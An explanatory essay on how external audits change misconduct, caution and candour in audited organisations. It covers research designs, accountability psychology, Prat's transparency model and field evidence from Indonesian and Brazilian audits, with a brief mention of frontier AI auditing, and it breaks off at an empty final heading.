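# How External Audit Changes Risk-Taking and Disclosure in the Organisations Audited

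## What an external audit is and how its effects on behaviour are measured

In an external audit, people from outside an organisation (the auditee) compare its records, conduct or products with stated criteria and report a conclusion. Accounting firms audit the financial statements of companies. Supreme audit institutions, the national bodies that audit public spending, examine ministries, agencies and local governments. Other outsiders examine factories, banks and, more recently, the companies that build advanced AI models.

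Audits exist largely because one party entrusts money or authority to another and cannot watch how it is used. Hay and Cordery, in *Evidence about the value of financial statement audit in the public sector*, call this the agency explanation: the party entrusted may be self-interested, idle or misguided, and without some check the other party will spend less or stay out of the arrangement. They also discuss less obvious motives, such as a manager hiring a good auditor to signal that the accounts are sound, or a government wanting political insurance in the form of an auditor who can take some of the blame when public managers fail. An audit can therefore expose people in the audited organisation or protect them, and either prospect gives them reasons to act differently, often long before any auditor arrives.

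### Audit, inspection, supervision and product evaluation

INTOSAI, the world association of supreme audit institutions, describes auditing in its *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019) as a systematic process of gathering and weighing evidence to determine "whether information or actual conditions conform to established criteria". The criteria may come from a law, an accounting standard or accepted good practice. Every audit involves at least three parties: the auditor, the body responsible for the matter under audit, and the users of the report, such as a parliament. A financial audit tests whether accounts are free from material misstatement, a compliance audit tests whether the audited body followed the rules that govern it, and a performance audit tests whether a programme is economical, efficient and effective.

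An auditor can give "reasonable" assurance, stating positively whether the accounts or conduct meet the criteria, or "limited" assurance, stating only that nothing came to light to suggest a breach. INTOSAI states that no audit can give absolute assurance. An auditor who finds problems can qualify the opinion, give an adverse one or decline to give any. An unfavourable opinion is not in itself a penalty. Hay and Cordery report that 40 of 720 audit reports on New Zealand local government bodies contained qualified, adverse or withheld opinions, and they found little sign that these had much effect on voters, ratepayers or chief executives.

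Inspection is narrower than audit. An official visits a site and checks its present state against fixed rules, often with the power to fine. Supervision is continuing examination by an official body that can order changes, such as requiring a bank to hold more capital. Most auditors can only report and recommend, although in some countries the supreme audit institution is a court whose decisions bind officials. An organisation has more to fear from an examiner who can give orders, so a result from supervised banks may not hold for an agency that faces only a critical report.

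Product evaluation examines what an organisation makes. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that tests of a single model cannot establish whether its developer is safe, because harm can also come from weak information security, poor management decisions, or a model that the company uses only internally. They define an audit as a systematic assessment that gives assurance about an organisation's claims or its compliance with standards. An assessment can involve verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of AI systems and the organisations that operate them, or both.

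### The course of one audit

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, publishes the procedure it follows, and GAO (2019) describes each step.

1. **Selection.** Congress mandates an audit, a committee requests one, or the head of GAO starts one.
2. **Notice.** GAO sends a letter that names the subject, the main questions and the estimated start date. It expects the agency to schedule an opening meeting, the entrance conference, within 14 days of the request.
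3. **Document review.** Auditors read records, interview staff and visit sites. If an agency withholds a record, GAO can eventually sue for it.
4. **Draft findings.** At an exit conference the two sides check the facts. GAO then sends a draft.
5. **Reply.** The agency generally has between 7 and 30 days to comment, and GAO expects one agreed position with reasons for any disagreement.
6. **Final report.** GAO records the disagreement, states its own view and usually prints the agency's letter.
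7. **Follow-up.** The agency has 180 days to tell Congress what it has done or plans to do about the recommendations, and GAO keeps a public database of those still open.

Before selection, the auditee can change almost anything, including whether officials steal, which projects they take on, how they buy and what they record. Once the notice arrives, it can no longer change much of this. In Brazil, for example, the federal comptroller picks municipalities for audit by public lottery. The comptroller's office then gathers information on the federal money the municipality received over the previous three to four years and sends 10 to 15 auditors for one or two weeks (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017, *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*). A mayor who hears the result of the draw cannot undo three years of spending, though he can still tidy the files, prepare his staff and think about his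 answers. The audit can therefore reduce theft in the years it covers only through what the mayor expected before the draw.

During the audit, the auditee decides how quickly and how fully to cooperate. GAO reported that the US Defense Department had "unduly delayed" a number of entrance conferences and the audits that depended on them. The department's scheduling improved in fiscal year 2020, when GAO was publishing quarterly figures on it. The auditee may also conceal evidence, which is more serious than delay. GAO's criminal investigators give no advance notice because a warning could lead people to hide or destroy evidence, and ordinary audits carry that risk whenever they are announced. After the report, the auditee can correct the fault, dispute it or wait for attention to fade. Its managers also revise their guess about when the auditors will return.

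How much the auditee can influence each step depends on the auditor's legal position. GAO has a statutory right to agency records and need not sign a confidentiality agreement to see them. AI developers usually give outside assessors access under individual contracts, and Brundage and colleagues observe that the developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

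### Three meanings of caution

People who say that audits make organisations more cautious may mean any of three things. The organisation may commit less misconduct, such as bribery or false invoicing. It may take less business or policy risk, for instance by lending less to new firms or dropping an untried programme. Or its decision-makers may reduce their own risk of being blamed. Their behaviour is defensive if they do this by choosing the option that is easiest to justify to an examiner over the one they think best serves the organisation's purpose.

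An audit can reduce misconduct and exposure to blame while increasing the risk of actual harm, as an invented example shows. The director of a town's waterworks knows that an old water main has about a 2 percent chance of bursting in any given month. A contractor he trusts could replace it within a month if he awarded the contract directly, whereas an open tender would take five months. In the past this contractor has paid him a small kickback on every direct award. When the national auditor announces that it may examine the town, the director gives up the kickback and holds a tender. This reduces both misconduct and his exposure to blame, since nobody can fault the paperwork even if the main bursts. But the chance of a burst before the repair rises from 2 percent to nearly 10 percent. Researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the audit made the waterworks more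 careful, depending on whether they counted kickbacks or burst pipes. A full assessment would also have to include any savings if the tender brought a lower price. Had the director been honest all along, the audit would still have led to the longer wait, but without stopping any kickback.

Misconduct can also fall because the audited organisation does less. Ramos (2018), in *Estimating the nature of political corruption*, concluded that Brazilian mayors facing a higher probability of audit requested less money for infrastructure projects. With fewer projects, there is less to steal, but the town also gets less infrastructure.

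### Disclosure and candour

Disclosure is information that an organisation releases to the public or a regulator, whether or not the law requires it. Candour means telling an auditor or the public relevant facts, including unfavourable ones, that one could have withheld. An agency that releases a memorandum under a court order has disclosed it without being candid. An engineer who tells the auditors about an unrecorded near-accident has been candid, even if the public never hears of it.

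An organisation can be candid with its auditor while disclosing little to the public, and the auditor's rules may be designed to keep the two separate. GAO can read an agency's drafts and internal deliberations, including records that freedom-of-information law shields from the public, but its policy is not to release records that originated in another body. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for AI, with full reports for boards and executives, and in some cases regulators, and redacted versions for everyone else. The reverse also happens when a company publishes a long safety report but coaches its staff to volunteer nothing in interviews with the auditor. Researchers can easily count published pages, but candour is much harder to measure because they would have to know what the auditee held back.

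### Why a simple comparison misleads

Comparing audited organisations with unaudited ones usually fails to measure the effect of audits, because auditors choose organisations where they expect problems.

Suppose a country has 100 town councils. Twenty are badly run and lose 20 percent of their budgets to fraud, while the other eighty lose 5 percent. An audit halves the loss wherever it takes place. The auditors know roughly which councils are badly run and audit those twenty, whose losses fall to 10 percent. The unaudited councils still lose 5 percent. Someone who compared only the two groups' losses after the audits would wrongly conclude that auditing doubles fraud.

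When organisations volunteer for an audit, the error tends to run the other way. Managers with sound accounts gain most from showing them to a demanding auditor, which is the signalling motive that Hay and Cordery describe. Their organisations would look better than the rest even if the audit changed nothing. Much misconduct is also discovered only when somebody looks for it, so a fair study has to look equally hard at both groups.

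### Three research designs

Random assignment means selecting by chance who is audited. If a lottery picks 50 of the 100 councils, each half will contain about ten bad councils and forty good ones, and each half would lose 8 percent on average without an audit. After the audits, the audited half loses 4 percent and the other half 8, so the comparison correctly puts the audit's effect at 4 percentage points. With only ten councils, the draw could easily put most of the bad ones in one group, making the estimate less reliable. Auditing one group must also not change how the other behaves. Avis and colleagues found that Brazilian mayors in places with local media reduced corruption after an audit in a neighbouring municipality. When an unaudited comparison group reacts in this way, the difference between the groups shrinks and the comparison understates the audit's effect.

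Regression discontinuity compares units just above and just below a cutoff that decides who is audited. Suppose auditors score every council for risk from 0 to 100 and audit those with 60 or more. A council with 59 points and one with 61 are nearly alike, but only the second is audited. If councils just below the cutoff lose 10 percent and those just above it lose 5, the audit has cut losses by about 5 percentage points. The estimate holds for councils near the cutoff and may be wrong for those scoring 15 or 95. It also fails if councils can manipulate their scores to stay under 60, so researchers check whether unusually many units fall just to one side of the cutoff, as Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2022) did for Chilean public bodies in *Distortions by Audit*.

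Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Suppose a new law subjects large councils to audit and exempts small ones:

| | Loss before the law | Loss after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large councils | 9% | 6% | −3 points |
| Small councils | 5% | 4% | −1 point |

Large councils still lose more than small ones after the law, so comparing the two groups only in that period would be misleading. Looking only at large councils would mean attributing the full 3-point fall in losses to the audits. But losses also fell by 1 point in the small councils, which were not audited, perhaps because of better accounting software, so the estimated effect of the audits is 2 points. This estimate assumes that losses in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. Researchers cannot observe this directly,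 but they can check whether losses in the two groups moved together in earlier years. The method suits rules that apply to some organisations before others, such as Section 404 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which covers companies' internal financial controls.

### A past audit and a higher chance of audit

Even in a well-designed study, "the effect of audits" can refer to two different quantities, and researchers have used the Brazilian lottery to measure both.

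Avis and colleagues measured the effect of a past audit by comparing municipalities that the lottery had drawn for the first time with municipalities that it had also drawn in an earlier round. Auditors examined both groups, which had faced the same odds of being drawn. Corruption was about 8 percent lower in the municipalities that had been audited before. If mayors had known the odds exactly, an earlier audit should have made little difference, except by changing who held office. The researchers' explanation is that mayors do not know how likely future audits are and adjust their estimate after experiencing one. The 8 percent excludes any deterrent effect the lottery has on all mayors, since it would affect both groups.

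Zamboni and Litschig (2018), in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, measured the effect of a higher chance of audit. In May 2009 the comptroller's office randomly chose 120 municipalities and told their mayors by letter that 30 of the 120 would be audited a year later. Their annual risk of audit was 25 percent, against roughly 5 percent elsewhere. In May 2010 auditors went to 30 of the warned municipalities and 30 others. Random assignment spreads earlier audits evenly across the two groups, so a difference in what the auditors found reflects how likely the mayors thought an audit was.

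A government that wants to know whether its audits have a lasting effect on the places audited needs to know the effect of a past audit. If it is considering whether to audit twice as many places, it needs to know the effect of a higher chance of being audited, which also influences the many organisations that will never be audited. Every municipality in these two comparisons faced some risk of audit, so neither result measures the effect of having an audit programme at all.

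## How being answerable changes individual judgement

An audit can change what an organisation does only by changing what the people in it decide. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how decisions are affected by accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's views or choices to someone. In a typical experiment, all participants receive the same problem and information. Some are randomly chosen and told that they will have to explain their answer to another person, while the rest believe that nobody will ask.

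Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on accountability in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and found that it can reduce errors of judgement, have no effect on them or make them worse. The effect depends on who asks people to explain their judgements, when people learn that they will have to explain them, and what they think the audience wants to hear.

### When people think harder and when they conform

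According to Lerner and Tetlock, people are most likely to think self-critically under these conditions:

- They learn that they will have to justify themselves before they have formed an opinion.
- They do not know the audience's views.
- They believe the audience cares about accuracy and about how they reached the decision, and has no particular answer in mind.
- They regard the audience as well informed and as having a legitimate reason to ask.

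People who must justify a judgement to someone whose opinion they do not know have to imagine objections from several sides and test their own view against them. Psychologists call this pre-emptive self-criticism. People who know the other person's opinion can avoid this work by adopting it. Those who have already committed themselves to a position tend to concentrate on finding reasons why they were right.

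Suppose a hospital manager has to choose between two scanners. If she knows from the start that a panel of engineers will question her, but not which scanner they prefer, she has good reason to look for weaknesses in both. If she hears that the head of the panel prefers the cheaper one, she can pick that and stop looking. If she learns of the panel only after signing the contract, she will probably spend the following weeks collecting evidence that she chose well.

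An audit can put an official in any of these positions. An official who expects an audit can consider the auditors' questions before deciding, but one who learns of it only afterwards can only defend decisions already made. Auditors publish many of their criteria, so officials partly know the auditors' views. Where a rule settles the matter, the auditor wants conformity, and usually the public does too. Conformity becomes a problem when the rules leave a choice open and the official picks whatever he guesses the auditor would have picked.

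People who think harder because they are accountable do not always decide better. Someone preparing for every possible objection may give weight to irrelevant details. Hall (2015) lists studies published between 1978 and 1990 that linked accountability to wasted resources, flawed performance evaluations and more age stereotyping.

### Having to justify the method or the result

Under process accountability, people must justify how they made a decision, while under outcome accountability they are judged only on how it turned out. Psychologists have mostly preferred process accountability. In an early comparison, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) had participants judge other people's attitudes, and later researchers cite the experiment as evidence that outcome accountability dampens complex thinking. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared demanding results to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter,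 which gives him a reason to try but doesn't tell him how.

*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviewed the case for process accountability and pointed to blind spots in it. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) then tested process accountability on a harder task in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*. They objected that most earlier experiments lasted a single session and used problems in which luck played little part and the experimenters already knew the right answer and the best method. People in such tasks have no chance to learn from their results, and following the recommended method reliably works.

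Chang and colleagues ran their experiment inside a forecasting tournament sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence services. Over ten months, 1,850 volunteers, most of them American, male and highly educated, could put probabilities on up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date. All of them took the same 90-minute training course in forecasting. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three forms of accountability:

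- **Outcome.** The researchers scored only the accuracy of the forecasts.
- **Process.** The researchers ignored accuracy. Half of the score came from behaviour that had gone with accurate forecasting in earlier years, such as updating often and linking to sources. The other half came from trained raters, who judged the written reasons for each forecast.
- **Hybrid.** Accuracy and process counted equally.

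The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened, and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (certain and wrong). A forecaster who gives 75 percent to the outcome that occurs, and 25 percent to the only alternative, scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the average. They also recorded how often raters changed their forecasts after reading a participant's reasons.

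| Accountability | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings after which the rater changed a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

Outcome accountability therefore produced the best forecasts. On a question with two possible answers, scores of 0.277 and 0.330 correspond roughly to giving the correct answer 63 percent and 59 percent. Individual forecasters in the outcome and process groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but the outcome group did better on later ones, which is consistent with its members learning from their results. The benefit of process accountability was that people who had to justify their reasoning wrote explanations that colleagues found more convincing. When raters changed their forecasts, 85 percent of the changes were improvements, whichever group had written the explanation.

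Process accountability may have done badly because Chang and colleagues scored the wrong things. They concede that nobody can rule this out, although in all three groups the forecasters who reported using the recommended methods more were also more accurate. Their comparison with forecasters who faced no accountability is weaker. That group scored 0.411, against 0.282 for a parallel outcome accountability group, but its members received neither training nor feedback, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign people to it at random. The lack of feedback might explain the difference, but the lack of training alone probably does not, since untrained forecasters under outcome accountability did as well as trained ones.

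### Caution and the pull of the status quo

Forecasters in a tournament lose only points when they are wrong, and nobody else suffers. Two older experiments dealt more directly with risk. In *Accountability and Risk Taking* (1991), Weigold and Schlenker found that people who already tended to avoid risk avoided it even more when they had to justify their choices, while habitual risk-takers did not become more cautious. If this holds outside the laboratory, the same audit could have a large effect on a cautious ministry and hardly any on a firm of speculators.

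In 1994, Tetlock and Boettger asked participants whether a drug that would help many patients but harm some should be on the US market. Participants accepted more risk from a drug already on sale than from one still awaiting approval, and having to justify the decision widened the difference. Those who had to justify their decision were also more inclined to delay it or pass it to someone else, as some officials do when they fear an audit.

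A regulator who approves a harmful drug can expect to hear from its victims, but patients whom a rejected drug would have saved usually never find out. A regulator who rejects a useful drug may therefore be doing so to avoid blame. The experiment does not show that accountable people value patients' lives less, because they may have thought harder about the victims they could foresee.

### Prat's model of the watched expert

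In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) showed that being watched can make a person's decisions worse even if he is rational and works no less hard. Economists call the person who decides the agent and the person he works for the principal. Holmström (1979) showed that a principal who worries about the agent's effort, and can write a contract based on what she observes, never loses by observing more. Prat considered agents who cannot have such a contract and who care only about looking competent.

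Prat's numerical example can be illustrated by a fund manager who must buy shares in either a new company or an old one. Each company is equally likely to do better. Half of all managers are good and half are bad, and neither the manager nor his investors know which he is. A bad manager's research is no better than a coin toss. A good manager's research always points to the new company when that company will do better, but it is no better than a coin toss when the old company will do better.

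When managers follow their research, a good manager chooses correctly three-quarters of the time and a bad one half the time, for an average of 5/8. The investors would like managers to follow their research.

Suppose first that the investors see only whether the choice was right. A correct choice raises their estimate of the chance that the manager is good from 1/2 to 3/5, and a wrong one lowers it to 1/3. The manager looks best by being right as often as possible, so he follows his research.

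Now suppose the investors can also see which shares he bought. If they assume that he followed his research, they will estimate the chance that he is good as follows:

| | New company did better | Old company did better |
|---|---|---|
| He bought the new company | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| He bought the old company | 0 | 1/2 |

Only a bad manager would miss a new company that did better, so missing one ruins a manager's reputation. Buying the new company never makes him look worse than buying the old one would have. Suppose his research points to the old company. The research is right two times out of three, so if he follows it, he can expect investors to put the chance that he is good at 1/3 on average. If he ignores it and buys the new company, he can expect them to put it at 5/9. He therefore buys the new company, as a good manager would be more likely to do, and so does every other manager in his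 position.

Investors can also work out that every manager buys the same shares whatever his research suggests, so they learn nothing about his ability from the purchase, and their estimate of it stays at 1/2. The choice of shares is right only half the time. Because the investors look at the portfolio, they lose the benefit of the research and cannot find out which managers are good at it.

This does not always happen. In the example, good managers are much better at recognising one situation than the other, so one choice makes a manager look far more competent. If a good manager could also recognise a superior old company at least three-quarters of the time, managers could follow their research while being watched, and investors would gain from watching. Prat's general condition is that investors should commit to not looking when one choice would make a manager look much more able than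 the other would. That is also when they would be most tempted to look once the manager had chosen.

Prat also varied how often the principal sees the consequences of the agent's action. The more likely she is to see them, the more of the action she can safely see, because the agent fears being caught in a failure. Prat's example is a health reform, whose provisions are visible at once but whose effects take years to appear. Someone judged on the provisions alone can copy what a competent reformer would propose with little risk of being found out. Prat infers that decisions should stay confidential until people can see their results. He notes that Sweden, despite its strong freedom-of-information law, gives citizens no right to information about a public decision until officials have carried it out.

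For empirical evidence, he cites a finding by Lakonishok and colleagues that US pension funds earned less on their shares than mutual funds, even though pension sponsors question managers about their strategy while mutual fund investors mostly look at returns. This fits the model, but the two kinds of fund differ in other ways that could explain the gap.

### Whether the model conflicts with the experiments

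In Prat's model, managers make worse decisions when investors can see what they choose, while many experiments found that people decide better when they must explain their method. These results are compatible because the observers see different things. Prat's investors see the choice and its result but never the research behind it, and the manager has no way to show them that research. Under process accountability, the examiner judges the reasons people give for their decisions.

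Forecasters judged on results alone did best in the tournament, but Prat's argument does not explain why. Chang and colleagues removed the probability from each written explanation before the raters read it, so a forecaster could not impress them by picking the number a competent person would be expected to pick. They suspect the process group fell behind because people who concentrate on following accepted practice experiment less and learn more slowly.

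Prat's model is closer to Lerner and Tetlock's finding about audiences with known views. In both, people choose what they expect the observer to approve of, but Lerner and Tetlock's subjects do so to save effort, while Prat's officials do so to protect their reputations. An auditor who keeps his opinions to himself may therefore make a lazy official think, but he will do little for a career-minded official who can work out alone which decision looks competent. That official needs a way to show what he knew, or an auditor who waits for the results.

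Auditors usually see the decision and the file together, often years before the results are clear. Whether Prat's problem arises then depends on whether the reasons for the decision can be documented. The waterworks director in the earlier example could show auditors a corrosion test on the old main, but he could hardly document his sense that a certain contractor works quickly. An honest director would have to give up useful knowledge, though a corrupt one could make the same claim about a contractor who bribes him.

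### What laboratory tasks leave out

Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen (2019), in *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, collected 266 experiments from 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016. They found that accountability had many desirable effects on individual decisions and behaviour, a more favourable picture than in much of the writing on public administration. They warn that the findings do not always carry over to government. About 83 percent of this research took place in laboratories and 73 percent relied on students, usually with artificial assignments. A meta-analysis, which would combine such results into average effects, was in preparation when Chang and colleagues wrote in 2017, but it does not seem to have appeared.

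The few experiments with working professionals have had mixed results. Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University, describes one in which professional regulators and students judged a case from conflicting and incomplete information. Those who felt accountable recalled the information more accurately and did not give undue weight to whatever they had read last. In *Do the Right Thing* (1999), advertising agency staff took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement, and accountability sometimes led them to stress information that was acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information. Many public managers have to judge cases, as the regulators did, and also please constituencies, as the advertising staff did.

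Laboratory participants also generally know that they are accountable, because the experimenter has just told them. Researchers use the term felt accountability for how far a person expects someone to ask for an explanation and judge it, which may differ considerably from what the law prescribes. The Utrecht researchers surveyed the chief executives of public agencies in seven countries in 2017 and received 498 replies, a response rate of 45 percent, according to Accountable Governance's *Research resources*. Such a survey can measure how accountable managers feel, but not establish by itself that the feeling changed their decisions, since managers who already decide carefully may also take their auditors more seriously.

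A participant in a laboratory experiment usually answers to one person for one decision, in a session that lasts about an hour. A public manager may answer to a minister, a court and an auditor who want different things, and has to decide whose demands come first. The manager's career may depend on the result. Managers can also ask a lawyer to draft their reasons or have a committee share the decision, which experiments rarely allow. GAO, for instance, expects a single agreed reply to its draft findings, so the official who explains a decision to the auditors may not be the one who made it.

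## How the chance of being audited deters misconduct

An official who is thinking of padding an invoice has to weigh what he would gain against the chance of being caught and the consequences if he is. The economist Gary Becker analysed crime in this way in 1968, and much of the research on audits still starts from his analysis.

### The deterrence condition

Misconduct pays if

gain > probability of detection × penalty

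Suppose a purchasing officer can add $10,000 to an invoice and keep the money. If auditors catch him, he will have to pay $50,000, including the money he took. They visit 5 percent of offices each year and spot half of the padded invoices there, so his chance of being caught is 2.5 percent and his expected penalty is $1,250. Auditing five times as many offices would raise the expected penalty to $6,250, which is still less than the $10,000 he would gain.

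The officer may also lose his job. If it is worth $60,000 more to him than any other job he could find, losing it brings the full penalty to $110,000.

| Offices audited each year | Probability of detection | Expected penalty, payment only | Expected penalty, payment and lost job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | $1,250 | $2,750 |
| 25% | 12.5% | $6,250 | $13,750 |

Neither more audits nor the threat of dismissal would deter the officer on its own, but the two together do. It would take less to deter an officer who strongly dislikes risking his livelihood. Shame in front of neighbours or a lost election adds to the penalty as a lost job does, though it is harder to value in money.

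Officials also choose how much to steal. In the online appendix to *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, Zamboni and Litschig (2018) model the penalty as a fixed multiple of the sum stolen. In their model, an official steals nothing if the probability of a penalty times that multiple is at least 1, because each stolen dollar then costs him at least a dollar on average. If the product is far below 1, he steals all he can, and a modest rise in audit risk may not change that. Between these extremes, he steals less as audits become more likely.

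In the same model, an audit deters only to the extent that it makes a penalty more likely. Suppose that half of frauds in audited offices end in a penalty. If fraud in unaudited offices is never penalised, raising the audit risk from 5 to 25 percent raises the probability of a penalty by 10 percentage points. If neighbours' complaints already bring a penalty in 45 percent of frauds in unaudited offices, the same increase in audits adds only 1 point.

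### Village roads in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested whether the prospect of an audit deters corruption in 608 villages on Java that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A national programme gave a typical village about $8,800 for such work, more than its ordinary annual budget. The government's audit agency normally examined about 4 percent of these projects. In 283 randomly chosen villages, officials learned that the agency would certainly audit theirs, after the village had fixed the design and budget but before construction began. Olken assigned whole subdistricts to one group or the other, since officials in neighbouring villages talk and might expect an audit too.

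Olken measured theft by comparing what each village claimed to have spent on its road with an independent estimate of the cost, rather than by using the auditors' findings. To make the estimate, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road to estimate how much material it contained, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Because some material is lost even without theft, such as sand that blows off trucks, the team also built four short test roads to estimate these normal losses.

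About 27.7 percent of reported road spending was missing in villages with the usual audit risk, compared with 19.2 percent in villages that expected an audit. Olken puts the effect at about 8 percentage points across his various calculations, or roughly 30 percent of what would otherwise have gone missing. The exact size is uncertain, and one calculation for the road alone gives a fall of 4.8 points, which could be due to chance. The village teams had reported prices close to market prices but billed for more rock and labour than went into the road, and the audits reduced this overbilling.

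The timing let Olken separate the effect of expecting an audit from the effect of undergoing one. His engineers finished measuring in August 2004, before the final audits in September. Auditors had visited one village in each subdistrict during construction to show that the threat was real, but the effect in those villages did not differ significantly from the effect in villages that auditors had not yet visited. Officials therefore seem to have stolen less because they expected an audit rather than because auditors had corrected them.

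Few of these officials had much reason to fear prison, since prosecutions at village level were rare. But the auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, and officials who had stolen might have to return the money in public. Expecting an audit reduced missing spending most in villages where the head faced re-election within two years. Olken estimates that only about 6 percent of spending went missing in those villages, which suggests that the risk of losing office was a large part of the penalty.

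On average, though, almost a fifth of the money still disappeared when an audit was certain. Auditors reported at least one fault in 90 percent of the villages, but most of these were procedural faults, which can raise suspicion without proving theft. Half of the villages had not kept the expenditure ledger properly, and 38 percent had not followed the rules for buying materials.

The auditors also did not check who got the jobs. In Olken's household survey, relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to do paid work on the road in audited villages than in others, and relatives of village officials were 8 points more likely. On average, 30 percent of households had someone who worked on the road. Olken suspects displacement, with officials giving jobs to relatives in place of some of the cash they would have stolen. He concedes that officials who wanted a better road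 might have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard. But they should then have hired more people with many social ties too, and he found no clear sign that they did.

### The threat of an audit in Brazil

Letters that Brazil's comptroller sent to 120 mayors in 2009 raised their annual risk of audit from about 5 to 25 percent. The increase was much smaller than in Indonesia, but the audits covered nearly everything the municipalities did with earmarked federal money, so Zamboni and Litschig could compare how the same threat affected different kinds of misconduct. They used auditors' findings from 30 of the warned municipalities and 90 others, including 60 that auditors had examined two months earlier.

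The threat greatly reduced corruption in purchasing. In municipalities with the usual risk, about 18 percent of the money auditors examined was involved in corrupt purchases. The share was about 10 percentage points lower in the warned municipalities, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4 to 17 points. The proportion of purchases with evidence of corruption was about 15 points lower, compared with 32 percent at the usual risk. Most of the reduction came in purchases where officials could restrict who bid. Corruption was already less common in open auctions, where the threat had no clear effect.

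Local health care did not improve. About half of the households in both groups told auditors that community health workers visited less often than the required once a month. Fraud in the cash benefit programme for poor families did not fall either, but there was little to prevent because most families already received the right amount.

Zamboni and Litschig attribute the differences to the penalty and to how much an audit raises the chance of incurring it. Officials who rig a purchase risk prison and leave documents that a prosecutor can use. Absent health workers risk at most their jobs and can dispute patients' accounts of their absence. Families who claim for children they do not have must deceive neighbours and local administrators, who can often discover the truth without an auditor. The explanation fits the deterrence model, but the researchers did not test it by varying penalties or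 evidence. The health result is also imprecise, since the data on monthly visits are compatible with anything from a 21-point fall in missed visits to a 21-point rise.

In the warned municipalities, auditors also found fewer cases in which officials had used a less competitive procedure than the law required for a purchase of that size. Such violations are hard to conceal, which suggests that officials had not merely hidden corruption better. The warned municipalities made fewer purchases through restricted procedures and bought in larger lots. Ramos concluded that mayors under a higher risk of audit asked for less infrastructure money, but Zamboni and Litschig found no marked difference in total federal transfers or municipal spending, so officials did not simply have less money to steal. Zamboni and Litschig could not check whether corruption moved to funds outside the comptroller's reach.

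The effect looks larger in Brazil than in Indonesia, even though the risk of audit rose by 20 percentage points in Brazil and 96 in Indonesia, but the two figures measure different things. Olken estimated how much money was missing in Indonesia, while the Brazilian figure is the full value of every inspected item in which auditors found corruption. Where the Brazilian auditors specified the sum affected, it came to about 40 percent of the amount they had investigated. Brazilian purchasing officials also faced heavier legal penalties than Indonesian village road builders.

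### The experience of an audit in Brazil

Avis and colleagues found that municipalities with an earlier audit had 8 percent fewer irregularities that the comptroller classed as moderate or severe corruption. Mismanagement, such as badly completed forms or poorly stored medicines, did not fall measurably, so the earlier audit does not seem to have made administrators more careful in general.

Brazilian mayors had good reason to be unsure of their risk of another audit, because the comptroller held seven audit lotteries in some years and only one in others. How much they learned from their neighbours' audits seems to have depended on local media. Each additional audited neighbouring municipality was associated with 7.5 percent less corruption in municipalities with a local AM radio station, but had no detectable effect in those without local media.

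A mayor may also learn from an audit what legal consequences he could face. Avis and colleagues found that an audit increased the likelihood of a later police operation against corruption in the municipality, or of a conviction of its mayor, by about 20 percent. The effect was concentrated in municipalities with their own judicial district. Using a model of how mayors and voters behave, they attribute 72 percent of the fall in corruption to mayors' fear of legal consequences, and much less to voters replacing corrupt mayors or to mayors worrying about re-election. The 8 percent fall in corruption is estimated directly from the lottery, but its division among these causes depends on the model's assumptions.

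### After the auditors leave

After an audit, people may expect another one or may expect the auditors to leave them alone for a while. Brazilian mayors could reasonably expect to be left alone at first, because the lottery excluded a municipality for three to twelve rounds after an audit, depending on the rule in force. Corruption was still lower when the auditors returned.

In Puerto Rico the effect did not last. Auditors there follow a timetable that mayors know in advance, auditing some municipalities shortly before an election and others shortly after. Research by Bobonis and colleagues, summarised by Zamboni and Litschig, found that audits just before an election reduced corruption by about 67 percent in the short run, but that the two groups were equally corrupt by the time of later audits. The effect may have faded because mayors who already know the timetable learn nothing from one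 audit about when the next will come.

Tax authorities audit far more often than comptrollers, and they keep each taxpayer's returns for the years that follow. In *Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior* (2015), DeBacker and colleagues used confidential US tax records to follow companies after an audit. The companies became gradually more aggressive about reducing their tax for a few years, then sharply less so. We would expect this pattern if managers thought a second audit was unlikely soon after the first but grew more likely with time. An audit may also have shown managers which tax positions the authority would accept. Tax authorities usually choose companies whose returns look suspicious, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from audits assigned by lottery.

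Individual taxpayers in the United Kingdom reacted differently. Advani, Elming and Shaw, in *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, studied more than 53,000 audits of people the tax authority had picked at random. For at least five years after the audit, these people reported more tax than similar people who had not been audited, although the difference shrank over time. It lasted longer for stable income, such as pensions, than for income that varies from year to year, such as earnings from self-employment. The researchers think this is because the authority learns from an audit what a person really earns. If someone's reported pension then falls by half, the authority will notice, but a self-employed plumber who reports less can plausibly claim to have had a bad year.

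The UK taxpayers may therefore have stayed more honest without expecting more audits than before, because the first audit had made certain lies easier to detect. An organisation whose circumstances change quickly would find it easier to return to misreporting, because last year's audit is little help in checking this year's figures.

### Auditors who do not tell the truth

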